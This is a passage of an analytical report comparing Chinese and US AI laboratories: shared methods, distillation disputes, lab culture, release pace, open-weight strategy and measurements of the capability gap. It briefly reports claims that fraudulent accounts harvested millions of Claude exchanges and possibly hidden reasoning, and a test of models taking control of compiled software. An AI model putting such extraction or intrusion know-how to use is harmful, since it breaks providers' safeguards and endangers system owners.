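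Foreign developers use Chinese methods too. Hernanz found the bias term DeepSeek uses to balance experts in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and in Trinity Large, from the American startup Arcee AI. *Complex KDA* (2026), by researchers with European funding and access to European supercomputers, extends Moonshot's attention mechanism. Lambert told Shao that Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, has adopted a Kimi model outright.

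The best-established case dates from 2021, when Jianlin Su and colleagues at a company in Shenzhen published rotary position embedding, a way of marking word order by rotating the numbers in keys and queries. Google used it in its PaLM model in 2022, Meta used it in Llama in 2023, and it became standard almost everywhere. Su later published the method that K3 uses to balance its experts.

All of these adopters published their designs, so the list leaves out any unpublished use of MLA or GRPO by the leading American laboratories.

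### Could a shared pool favour China?

If everyone can read the same papers, open research helps one country more than another only when the countries differ in some other way. One possible difference is skill, since a paper is of little use to a laboratory without people who can rebuild the method and find out why it fails on their machines. This explains why China gains more from open research than a country with few AI engineers does, but not why it would gain more than the United States, whose laboratories have plenty of such people, many of them trained in China.

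Shared constraints are a more plausible explanation. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips, and Moonshot used H800s for K2 and K2.5. A technique for getting around slow links is more useful to Moonshot than to a company that can buy faster ones. In a more extreme example from Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp launched with working software for Huawei and Cambricon chips. Other Chinese companies could use this work immediately, but it is almost useless to OpenAI.

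The same article suggests that the need to control costs pushed Chinese developers towards mixture-of-experts models in general. The advantage is weaker there because American companies also want cheaper models and have more customers to serve. Lambert added that constraints differ among Chinese laboratories, which is one reason they reject some of each other's methods.

Secrecy lets American companies learn from Chinese reports without disclosing their own methods, but they also hide those methods from each other and so repeat some of the same research. Which effect is larger can't be determined from technical reports. Of these explanations, only shared constraints has direct support in the technical record, and it covers a fairly narrow group of methods, those that save memory, cope with slow links or run on Chinese chips.

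### Distillation as the rival explanation

Chinese laboratories may also be keeping up by training on the outputs of American models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was continuing to do this. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

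DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained some. Lambert did not think Anthropic's figures amounted to theft on a mass scale. Lambert considered the biggest unknown to be how much of the activity involved breaking into a service to extract a model's hidden reasoning, and how much was ordinary paid use by a customer building a competitor. Academic researchers and small American companies routinely engage in that kind of paid use, so Lambert warned against rules that treat the two alike.

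DeepSeek's own experiments give some idea of how much a model can learn from that many exchanges. For the R1 paper, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model separately with two methods. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought it to 47% on a difficult American mathematics competition, while training on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, brought it to 73%. Distillation can clearly transfer reasoning skill, and for a small model it can work better than large-scale reinforcement learning.

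By that standard, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are few and Moonshot's 3.4 million are many. But an exchange may be only one step in a long task. SemiAnalysis recorded its staff's programming sessions with Claude and found a median of 65 turns per session. If Moonshot's exchanges came from sessions of about that length, they would make up about 52,000 sessions. That many sessions could still noticeably improve a model's programming, though they would contain very little text compared with the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain K2.

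Distillation depends on the student model already being good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2023 that weak open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but gained little factual accuracy. They concluded that the way to improve such models was to build a better base model. The Qwen model in DeepSeek's test was a better base, which is probably why it learned so much more. Students also learn less from ordinary answers than from the full reasoning behind them, which American companies usually hide or summarise.

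A developer can learn almost nothing about how a model was built from its answers. DeepSeek could not have learned how to compress keys and values by talking to Claude, nor could Moonshot have learned how to keep Muon stable. Distillation is therefore a poor explanation for the methods in this section. It is a much better explanation for high scores in programming and tool use, where good examples are expensive to produce. A model built with methods that distillation can't explain may still owe its high scores to distillation. If American companies blocked distillation and the gap in those skills suddenly widened, that would suggest it had mattered a great deal.

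### Originating and following

DeepSeek and Moonshot have plainly done original research, so it is wrong to say that Chinese laboratories only copy. MLA, DeepSeek's sparse attention and KDA each improved on the best published alternative, and competent rivals adopted them after running their own tests. Nvidia also uses a balancing method from DeepSeek.

Nearly all of this work makes existing kinds of model cheaper to train or run, while the new kinds came from the United States. OpenAI released the first widely used chatbot and the first reasoning model, and Anthropic's Claude Code did much to establish the programming agent. Lambert expects this division to continue, with Chinese companies quickly following once others have shown what to aim for. Rotary position embedding is the strongest counterexample because the leading American developers of its day built on it, but like the other Chinese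 techniques, it is a component rather than a new kind of model.

The comparison is not entirely fair to either side. Everyone can see a new kind of product, but an American company that invented something like MLA in 2023 would probably have kept quiet about it, so some Chinese "firsts" may only be the first publication. Chinese laboratories, meanwhile, have fewer spare chips for trying out ideas for new kinds of models.

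Training with less computation still counts as progress. Moonshot AI said in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that its combined improvements made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier, which means that K3 needs roughly 40% of the computation to get the same result. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year. With access to everything its Chinese rivals had published, Moonshot improved at about the field's long-term rate. That is enough to stay close behind the United States, but a laboratory that hoped to overtake it through better methods alone would have to improve faster.

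## How Chinese laboratories work and compete

The argument also depends on China's many laboratories turning good methods into better models quickly. Technical reports list methods but contain little about who did the work, how colleagues get on or why a company gave the result away. Visitors and laboratory heads have described these things, and the dates of model releases provide a partial check on their accounts.

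### Inside the laboratories

Nathan Lambert toured China for about nine days in late April and early May 2026 with a group of other AI writers and researchers. His account of the trip, *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects), covers visits to Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and the startup 01.ai. He also met the teams that build models at Xiaomi, the food-delivery company Meituan and the payments company Ant Group. Lambert did not visit DeepSeek, though at least two others in the group met some of its staff.

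At all of these laboratories, many of the core contributors were still students. According to Interconnected (2026), a newsletter by another member of the group, these students are usually called interns for a year or two but have the same access to data and chips as full-time staff. They are in their mid-twenties on average, and most have never studied abroad. The laboratories said experience in older branches of AI was of little use. Professors are happy to lend their students, because universities have too few chips and the laboratories let the students publish.

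Lambert wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, and that people considering one at Google worry that the company will keep them away from important work. A doctoral student at Tsinghua who publishes at NeurIPS may also be helping to build the next Kimi or GLM model, while a student at Stanford usually has to graduate first. China may therefore get more frontier work per conference author than the United States does, although nobody has counted the interns.

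Lambert thought Chinese laboratories were good at catching up partly because their researchers fight less over credit. A large model combines many small improvements, and its developers often have to drop a clever idea because it clashes with the rest. Chinese researchers seemed more willing to accept this and to do dull work. In the United States, by contrast, office politics is rumoured to have wrecked Meta's Llama team, and Lambert had heard that one laboratory paid a top researcher to stop complaining that the final model left out their idea. He admitted to Shao that such anecdotes were mostly storytelling devices. Nobody has measured how often good ideas lose out to office politics in either country.

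Every laboratory wanted more Nvidia chips. Staff spoke well of using Huawei's chips to serve users, but Nvidia's remained the standard for training. When the visitors mentioned roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher, their hosts were astonished, according to Interconnected.

An employee of one of the laboratories replied in the comments on Interconnects that "tribalism between Chinese labs is real" and that people had probably hidden it from a guest. The employee agreed that China's engineering culture helps with execution and fast iteration, but doubted that it could produce a superintelligence without people who think across science, politics and morality, whom a pure engineering mindset tends to drown out. The comment is anonymous, but *Eight Days in China* supports its claim about tribalism. White, another visitor, heard about two teams at one company that raced to solve the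 same problem and would not share their interim results.

The visitors saw what the companies were willing to show them. Lambert told Shao that two to four communications staff usually sat in on the meetings, with up to five at Alibaba, and that some researchers' managers also attended. He thought the companies had agreed to the visits because they want to look good to Western audiences. Only about 30% of the group spoke Mandarin. The three published accounts describe many of the same meetings, so their agreement about students or credit is little more evidence than a single account would provide.

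### What Chinese research leaders say

The people who run Chinese laboratories are more critical of them than the visitors were. Several spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, said that China's success with open models might give a false impression, because most American models are closed, and that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* has a translation.

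Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, said that China has an enormous number of very strong researchers, who can work out how to do something within months once somebody has shown it is possible. But he said too few will take on problems that may have no solution, such as models that keep learning after training. He blamed the economy, the business environment and culture.

Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders in the next three to five years at "below 20 percent" and called even 20% very optimistic, according to Liu in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. A 20% chance spread evenly over four years is about 5% a year. Business Today (2026), relying on a Bloomberg report, described a narrower question, whether a Chinese company could leapfrog OpenAI or Anthropic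 "through fundamental breakthroughs". On that reading, Lin left room for overtaking by other means, such as steady improvement.

Lin's main reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much, and said that American companies put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba uses most of its own to serve customers. Executives who are short of chips have an interest in stressing the shortage, and Lin did not explain how he arrived at 20%. But none of the three men sounded confident, even though they all had a commercial interest in doing so.

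A more detailed but less certain statement is attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In late July 2026, a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online. Bloomberg could not verify it. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek then suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments. His frustration may suggest that the transcript is at least partly genuine, since he would have less reason to be angry if it were entirely invented.

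In the translation published by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, Liang says AI talent "isn't scarce" and that any shortage lasts two or three years because companies can train people quickly. He called computing power the biggest constraint, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. If Liang is right, China's large supply of researchers is a weaker advantage than the headcounts suggest, since other countries could train more people too. But Liang runs the laboratory that Chinese researchers admire most and can hire almost anyone in the country, so talent may look more plentiful to him than to the head of a smaller company.

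Liang also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, or preparing examples for the model to learn from, because good labelling was expensive. Lambert heard similar things elsewhere. American laboratories reportedly pay outside companies more than $10 million for a single training environment, a simulated workplace in which a model practises tasks. Chinese laboratories found their domestic suppliers poor, so their own researchers spend a good deal of time building these environments. Part of China's larger workforce is therefore doing work that American laboratories pay others to do, instead of testing new ideas.

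Opinions differ on whether Chinese laboratories can take on riskier research. Academic leaders told Lambert that they were trying to encourage it, but some people in industry doubted that much would change soon, because the education system rewards memorisation. Shao partly disagreed, describing the younger founders she meets as confident and individualistic. Liang has tried to encourage such research at DeepSeek through a policy that compulsory tasks should take up no more than half of a researcher's time, with the rest left for whatever interests them, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

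### How often laboratories release models

China's releases can look relentless partly because several companies release models at around the same time. In April 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Ant Group and DeepSeek all released open models within five days, and White wrote that in China it felt like business as usual. Each company released one model, so the cluster doesn't show how quickly any single company produces them.

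The table lists flagship models, each the most capable general or reasoning model its laboratory offered at the time of release. The average gap for January 2025 to February 2026 is the time between the first and last releases in the middle column, divided by the number of intervals between consecutive releases.

| Laboratory | January 2025 to February 2026 | Average gap (months) | Later releases include |
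|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 (Jan), R1-0528 (May), V3.1 (Aug), V3.2 (Dec) | 3.7 | V4 (Apr 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 (Jan), K2 (Jul), K2 Thinking (Nov), K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 4.0 | K2.6 (Apr 2026), K3 (Jul), K3.1 Pro (Oct) |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (Jul), GLM-4.6 (Sep), GLM-4.7 (Dec), GLM-5 (Feb 2026) | 2.3 | GLM-5.2 (Jun 2026) |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max (Jan), Qwen3 (Apr), Qwen3-Max (Sep), Qwen3.5 (Feb 2026) | 4.3 | Qwen4-Max (Nov 2026) |
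| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (Feb), o3 (Apr), GPT-5 (Aug), GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec) | 2.5 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (all by Oct 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep), Opus 4.5 (Nov), Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 2.4 | Claude Fable 5 (by Jul 2026), Fable 5.1 (by Nov) |

On this count, only Z.ai kept up with the two American companies. The averages depend on which updates count as flagships. Adding DeepSeek's smaller updates of March and September 2025 would cut its average gap between flagships to 2.2 months, but the table also leaves out some OpenAI releases, such as GPT-4.1. So individual Chinese laboratories do not clearly release models more often than American ones. Together, the four Chinese laboratories released more flagships than the two American companies, 16 compared with 11, because there were more of them.

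A short gap between releases is weak evidence of fast progress. If one laboratory releases a model every three months and gains three points on a test each time, and another releases one every six months and gains six, both improve by 12 points a year. Many of the releases in the table are small steps of this kind. Moonshot built K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 on the network it had trained for K2, and DeepSeek kept building on V3's network until V4.

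Frequent releases keep a laboratory's public model closer to its internal one. If a laboratory improves steadily and releases a model every four months, its public model is on average two months behind its internal one. Releasing every two months cuts that to one month. On a chart of the gap between China and the United States, this would look like a one-time gain of one month.

Many new Chinese companies needed only six months to get close to the best open models, and some started only after DeepSeek's success, according to Lambert, whom Willison (2025) quoted in November 2025. This is strong evidence that skilled staff and published methods make it easy to catch up with other open models. That ease also helps explain why the field became so crowded.

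### The costs of a crowded field

Liang thinks China has too many companies building foundation models. He told investors that the United States has perhaps three serious ones, while in China "every player does the same thing" and spreads its resources thin. He expected three or four Chinese companies to survive.

Interconnected's notes allow a rough estimate of the waste. Some laboratories said that for every five chips, they use three for research, one for pretraining and one for the later stages of training. Suppose ten equal laboratories divide their chips this way and all pretrain nearly the same model. Nine of the ten pretraining runs are redundant and use 18% of all the chips. The later stages could waste as much again if the laboratories train for the same skills. Repeated experiments could waste even more, because research uses three fifths of the chips. Publication reduces that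 part of the waste only where a laboratory publishes what failed as well as what worked.

This estimate leaves out chips that serve users. Including them would make the duplicated training a smaller share of the total. Lin's remark about serving customers suggests that this share is much smaller at Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, than at a startup.

Low prices also hold the laboratories back. DeepSeek's cheap models set off a price war among Chinese developers in 2024, and Liang said in 2026 that prices were already low enough for another. A company that sells access near cost has less money for chips and data, but low prices also force it to make its models efficient. Liang considered cost a lasting Chinese strength because American companies have not had to take it as seriously. At the January summit, Lin similarly asked whether rich laboratories waste chips on models that prove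 useless.

The travellers disagreed about working hours. Interconnected reported that some researchers worked through a national holiday and probably slept on cots in the office hallway, and that one hosted the group for two days despite having a fever. White visited a laboratory on a holiday weekend and found about six engineers at their desks. He called it a myth that Chinese staff win by working longer, and said that many arrive at 10 or 11 in the morning and leave at 7. DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime, according to the leaked minutes. Hours probably vary widely between companies, and none of these accounts is evidence that long hours speed up Chinese research as a whole.

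Companies also lose people to their rivals. Researchers told Lambert that changing employers was normal, and that they often went wherever the mood was best at the time. Even Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen team as it became the most popular open model family, has since left. A departure like that disrupts the team, but the knowledge usually stays in the country.

### When rivalry helps

*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by the economist Philippe Aghion and four co-authors, compared British industries between 1973 and 1994 and found that innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell. It measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often.

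Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are. Companies that are level with each other earn little, so each has a strong reason to get ahead and escape the competition for a while. A company far behind has less reason to invest, because catching up would only bring it into a market where everyone earns little, and fiercer competition makes that reward even smaller.

Chinese laboratories are in both positions, nearly level with one another but behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Being nearly level encourages each to release a slightly better or cheaper model than the last. Tang Jie says they keep chasing each other, with one ahead and then another. A Chinese company that catches up with the American companies still faces a dozen domestic rivals selling something similar for less, which could help explain why Yao sees so much effort going into safe problems. A risky project might take three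 years, and if it worked and the company published the method, other laboratories would copy it within about a year. The study is only a loose guide, though, because it covered mostly older industries and companies that did not give their inventions away.

Rivalry between companies can be more useful when engineers often move between them. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) examines why Silicon Valley pulled ahead of Route 128, the cluster of computer companies around Boston, in the 1980s. Both had excellent universities and plenty of engineers, but Silicon Valley's engineers spread practical knowledge by changing jobs often and swapping advice with friends at competing companies. The Boston companies were more secretive and tried to make everything themselves.

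Beijing resembles Silicon Valley in some ways. Competing laboratories are a short walk or taxi ride apart, and their staff move between them and speak well of each other's work. New employees bring knowledge that technical reports leave out. But Chinese companies also tend to build everything in-house, as companies along Boston's Route 128 did. Lambert noted that Meituan and Xiaomi train their own general models, where similar American companies would buy a service. Chinese law also lets an employer bar senior technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years if it compensates them, whereas California has long refused to enforce such agreements.

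*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which companies hired AI workers from which others, using employment records from the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia for 2010 to 2022. A company's position on this map improves when it hires from many companies, especially well-connected ones. An improvement of one standard deviation was associated with a market value about 2.3% higher the next year, even after controlling for the number of AI workers and other differences.

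That is a modest effect, and successful companies may simply attract people from everywhere. The study also leaves out China and measures market value, which is not the same as research progress. Still, it supports the idea that where a company's staff come from matters as well as how many it has. The leading laboratories in the United States are also close together and hire from each other constantly, so mobility should help Beijing do well but gives little reason to expect it to beat San Francisco.

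### Why companies give their models away

Chinese companies have several practical reasons for letting anyone download models that were expensive to build. The first is feedback. Lambert wrote that Meituan and Ant Group need strong models for their own products, and that outside developers find weaknesses for free. The companies can then improve the model and keep a private version for internal use.

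Outside developers also improve open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official models with versions that outsiders had trained further. In every size class, the best outside versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on standard tests. The gain was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so outside training helps least with the flagship models that set the frontier.

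Openness helps with hiring too. In an interview before R1, Liang said that his company loses little by publishing, that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that openness "attracts talent" (Fortune, 2025). White heard the same from other laboratories. One laboratory head told the visitors that releasing the weights keeps researchers honest, because outsiders can check whether a model is as good as its makers say.

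Foreign customers are another reason to release models openly. A bank in Frankfurt may refuse to send its customers' records to a server in Hangzhou, but it can download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines, where the developer can't see the records. Some companies are still reluctant to admit using Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models freely in their papers.

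A company can still make money from a model it has given away. Few customers own enough hardware to run a model with a trillion parameters, so most pay somebody to run it for them. DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached at least $400 million by July 2026, according to Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026). But a cloud company with cheaper chips could download the same weights and charge less.

American export controls may also have encouraged openness. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The timing is consistent with developers turning to models that nobody could take away from them. But other events, including model launches, happened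 in the same weeks, and the rise for China-linked projects amounts to only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks.

Download figures reflect the effects of this openness. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face.

| Total downloads (millions) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2025 | 97 | 177 |
| By March 2026 | 1,150 | 723 |
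| Of which the largest family | 942 (Qwen) | 476 (Llama) |
| Of which all others | 208 | 247 |

China's lead in downloads comes entirely from Qwen. Without each country's largest model family, the United States would still be slightly ahead. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Automated systems inflate the figures by fetching the same file repeatedly. The figures also understate use when a company downloads a model once and serves it to a million people.

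Other measures also show a shift to Chinese models. In February 2026, 70% of new models that developers adapted from an existing model were based on a Chinese one, up from 10% in November 2023. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the text processed by leading open models in January 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among research papers that used a single family of models, Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, and Qwen alone nearly half.

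Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with a target for its size. Two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. Developers will switch from Chinese models when an American company offers a good open one.

Wide use of their models gives Chinese laboratories more feedback and a better reputation, which should help them somewhat. It also helps foreign rivals. Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly with Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). The download figures do not measure how much faster a laboratory improves because outsiders use its small models.

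### Will it last?

ByteDance shows that a Chinese company can do well while keeping most of its models private. Its Doubao app had 100 million daily users during the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026, so it gets plenty of feedback without releasing its weights. Other Chinese laboratories fear ByteDance more than any other domestic rival.

Elsewhere, the decision to release a model openly seems to depend on its size. Interconnected found that some laboratories saw no point in releasing models of a trillion parameters or more, because hardly anyone can run them at home, and preferred to sell access. Others thought they had to release an open model of that size to be taken seriously. Most of these laboratories belonged to large companies with other sources of income, so they had little to lose financially by doing so.

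Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max private largely continues its earlier practice. In 2025 the company withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max while releasing many other models. Since small models account for most of Qwen's downloads, Alibaba can keep its best model private without losing much popularity among developers. Moonshot, by contrast, kept Kimi k1.5 private in January 2025 but has released the weights of its flagship models since K2.

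Stock listings will test these commitments, because public shareholders usually want to know why a company gives away its main product. Z.ai has already gone public in Hong Kong, as Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* noted. Yang and colleagues reported that DeepSeek was considering a Shanghai listing in 2027, although the leak may have delayed it. According to The Standard, Liang said that openness and earning money can go together, and that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open. He had supplied 40% of the money in the company's first funding round himself, so he had more freedom to say this than the head of a startup that depends on outside investors.

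The government still supports openness. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made open source part of national digital strategy, and a policy document in 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. Xi Jinping told the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference to "encourage open-source development", as Jin and colleagues noted. The visitors found no sign that officials force laboratories to release their models, and attributed the differences between companies to money.

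Other policies point towards more control. In April 2026 China's main economic planning agency told Moonshot, ByteDance and the startup StepFun to refuse American investment unless they had permission, according to White. In the same week it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. A government that guards its AI companies this closely might also start to object when they publish their best work. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so officials who saw a model as a military or economic asset would have to act before its release.

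Openness also suits laboratories that are behind, because they gain users and recruits while giving away little that the leaders lack. If one of them took the lead, each release would give its advances to American as well as Chinese competitors. Liang has promised to stay open anyway, but no Chinese laboratory has yet had a lead to protect, and several have good reasons to close their models if they gain one.

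Keeping model weights private would affect the pace of research less than withholding technical reports, since a company could sell access to a private model and still publish how it works. If Chinese companies also stopped publishing their methods, each would depend more on hiring people from its rivals.

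## Measuring the capability gap between Chinese and US models

If talent, openness and rivalry make China's progress faster than America's, the best Chinese models should get closer to the best American ones over time. Evaluators' estimates of the gap for 2026 range from a few weeks to about eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests they use and how they convert scores into months.

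### The newest results

China's best recent result is from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 23 October 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its general index (Willison, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. On this index, K3.1 Pro therefore trailed the best US model by at most the time since Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

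The index is a poor guide to change over time, though. In August, Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.2 at 53, the same score it gave Fable 5.1 in October, so it probably made the index harder between those dates. Artificial Analysis also gave 52 to Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that fits on a good laptop and has about one sixtieth as many parameters as the DeepSeek model that scored one point higher. Either Alibaba's model is unusually capable for its size or the index doesn't distinguish well between strong models.

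Chinese models also did well in two specialised tests from the autumn. Anthropic tried GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks that involve breaking into compiled software. According to the passage Willison quoted, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview in April, less than six months earlier. In *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work by Surge AI, which sells training data, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol 22%. Kimi K3 scored only 13.4%, so a high place on a general index doesn't guarantee skill at a particular job.

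The outlook for China may be worse than these scores suggest. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, so it could prove right even if K3.1 Pro's measured score is also accurate.

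### How scores become months

New models come out weeks apart and rarely score the same, so the measured lag depends partly on how each Chinese model is matched with an earlier American one.

Epoch AI first combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 has 150 points on it. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI then

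1. takes the score of the best Chinese model available,
2. finds the last day on which the best American model was no more than one point ahead of that score, and
3. counts the time between the two days.

On 11 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model in the data was Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, was more than one point ahead, with 146.8. The last day that satisfied the rule was therefore 15 April, and the lag was eight months. The lag grew by one day each day until a better Chinese model came out.

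Over the whole period to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Small revisions to the scores can change the estimated lag a lot. By May 2026, Epoch AI had collected more test results and raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, from 144.6 points to 146.5, within a point of o3's revised score. Under the same rule, the revised scores would reduce the lag on 11 December from eight months to at most about six.

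The measured lag depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026 and found that the open models lagged by an average of four months. The best open models in that period were nearly all Chinese, so this is close to a comparison of China with the United States. Epoch AI used a lenient definition of catching up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

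The average difference in score over those months was eight points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so eight points is about seven months of progress. Four, six and seven months are all fair descriptions of the gap.

### CAISI's estimate of eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates AI models for the government. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026.

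CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from the design of school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task. Before any rescaling, the formula is

log(odds of solving the task) = ability − difficulty

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has even odds, or a 50% chance. The method gives more credit for solving hard tasks, and it can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

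CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI then looked for an older American model with about the same ability as V4 Pro and found GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

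The formula's main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score, which hides how performance varies between tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition maths problems and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92%, but on PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Changing the mix of tests would therefore change the measured lag. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software, science, maths and abstract reasoning.

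### Why 2.7% and eight months can both be true

Stanford HAI's AI Index, published the same spring, said the gap had "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported the Index's finding that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464.

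Arena uses the same kind of scale as CAISI, so the 39-point difference translates into a chance of winning a vote:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556

Users can be expected to prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a real advantage, but few people would notice it in a single conversation.

The 2.7% lead is 39 divided by 1,464, and it is meaningless because Arena scores have no natural zero. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the American model would still win 56% of votes, but its lead would fall to 1.6%.

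The 56% is consistent with an eight-month lag for two reasons. The first is that Arena users mostly ask questions that both models can answer well, whereas CAISI includes tasks that many models fail. CAISI's own results show a wider gap on harder tasks. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three percentage points on the maths problems mentioned above and by six on graduate-level science questions, but by 34 on PortBench and 33 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

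The second reason is that a gap in scores and a lag in months are different quantities. They are connected by the speed of the leader:

lag ≈ gap in score / rate at which the American frontier rises

A small gap in scores can still mean a long lag, depending on how fast the best American score is rising. If the best American score on Arena rose by five points a month, a 39-point gap would be a lag of about eight months, but at 40 points a month it would be a lag of about one month.

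Bloomberg Intelligence also reports the gap as a percentage. Its figure averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was 9% in May and 6% in June, and China Daily gave about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The fall probably reflects better Chinese models, but on tests scored from 0 to 100, a percentage gap also shrinks when both countries' models approach full marks, even if one country stays just as many months behind.

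### Kimi K3's strong rankings and weak hacking

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of one model leading to very different estimates of the gap. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and tied GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, as reported in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that K3 had toppled the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

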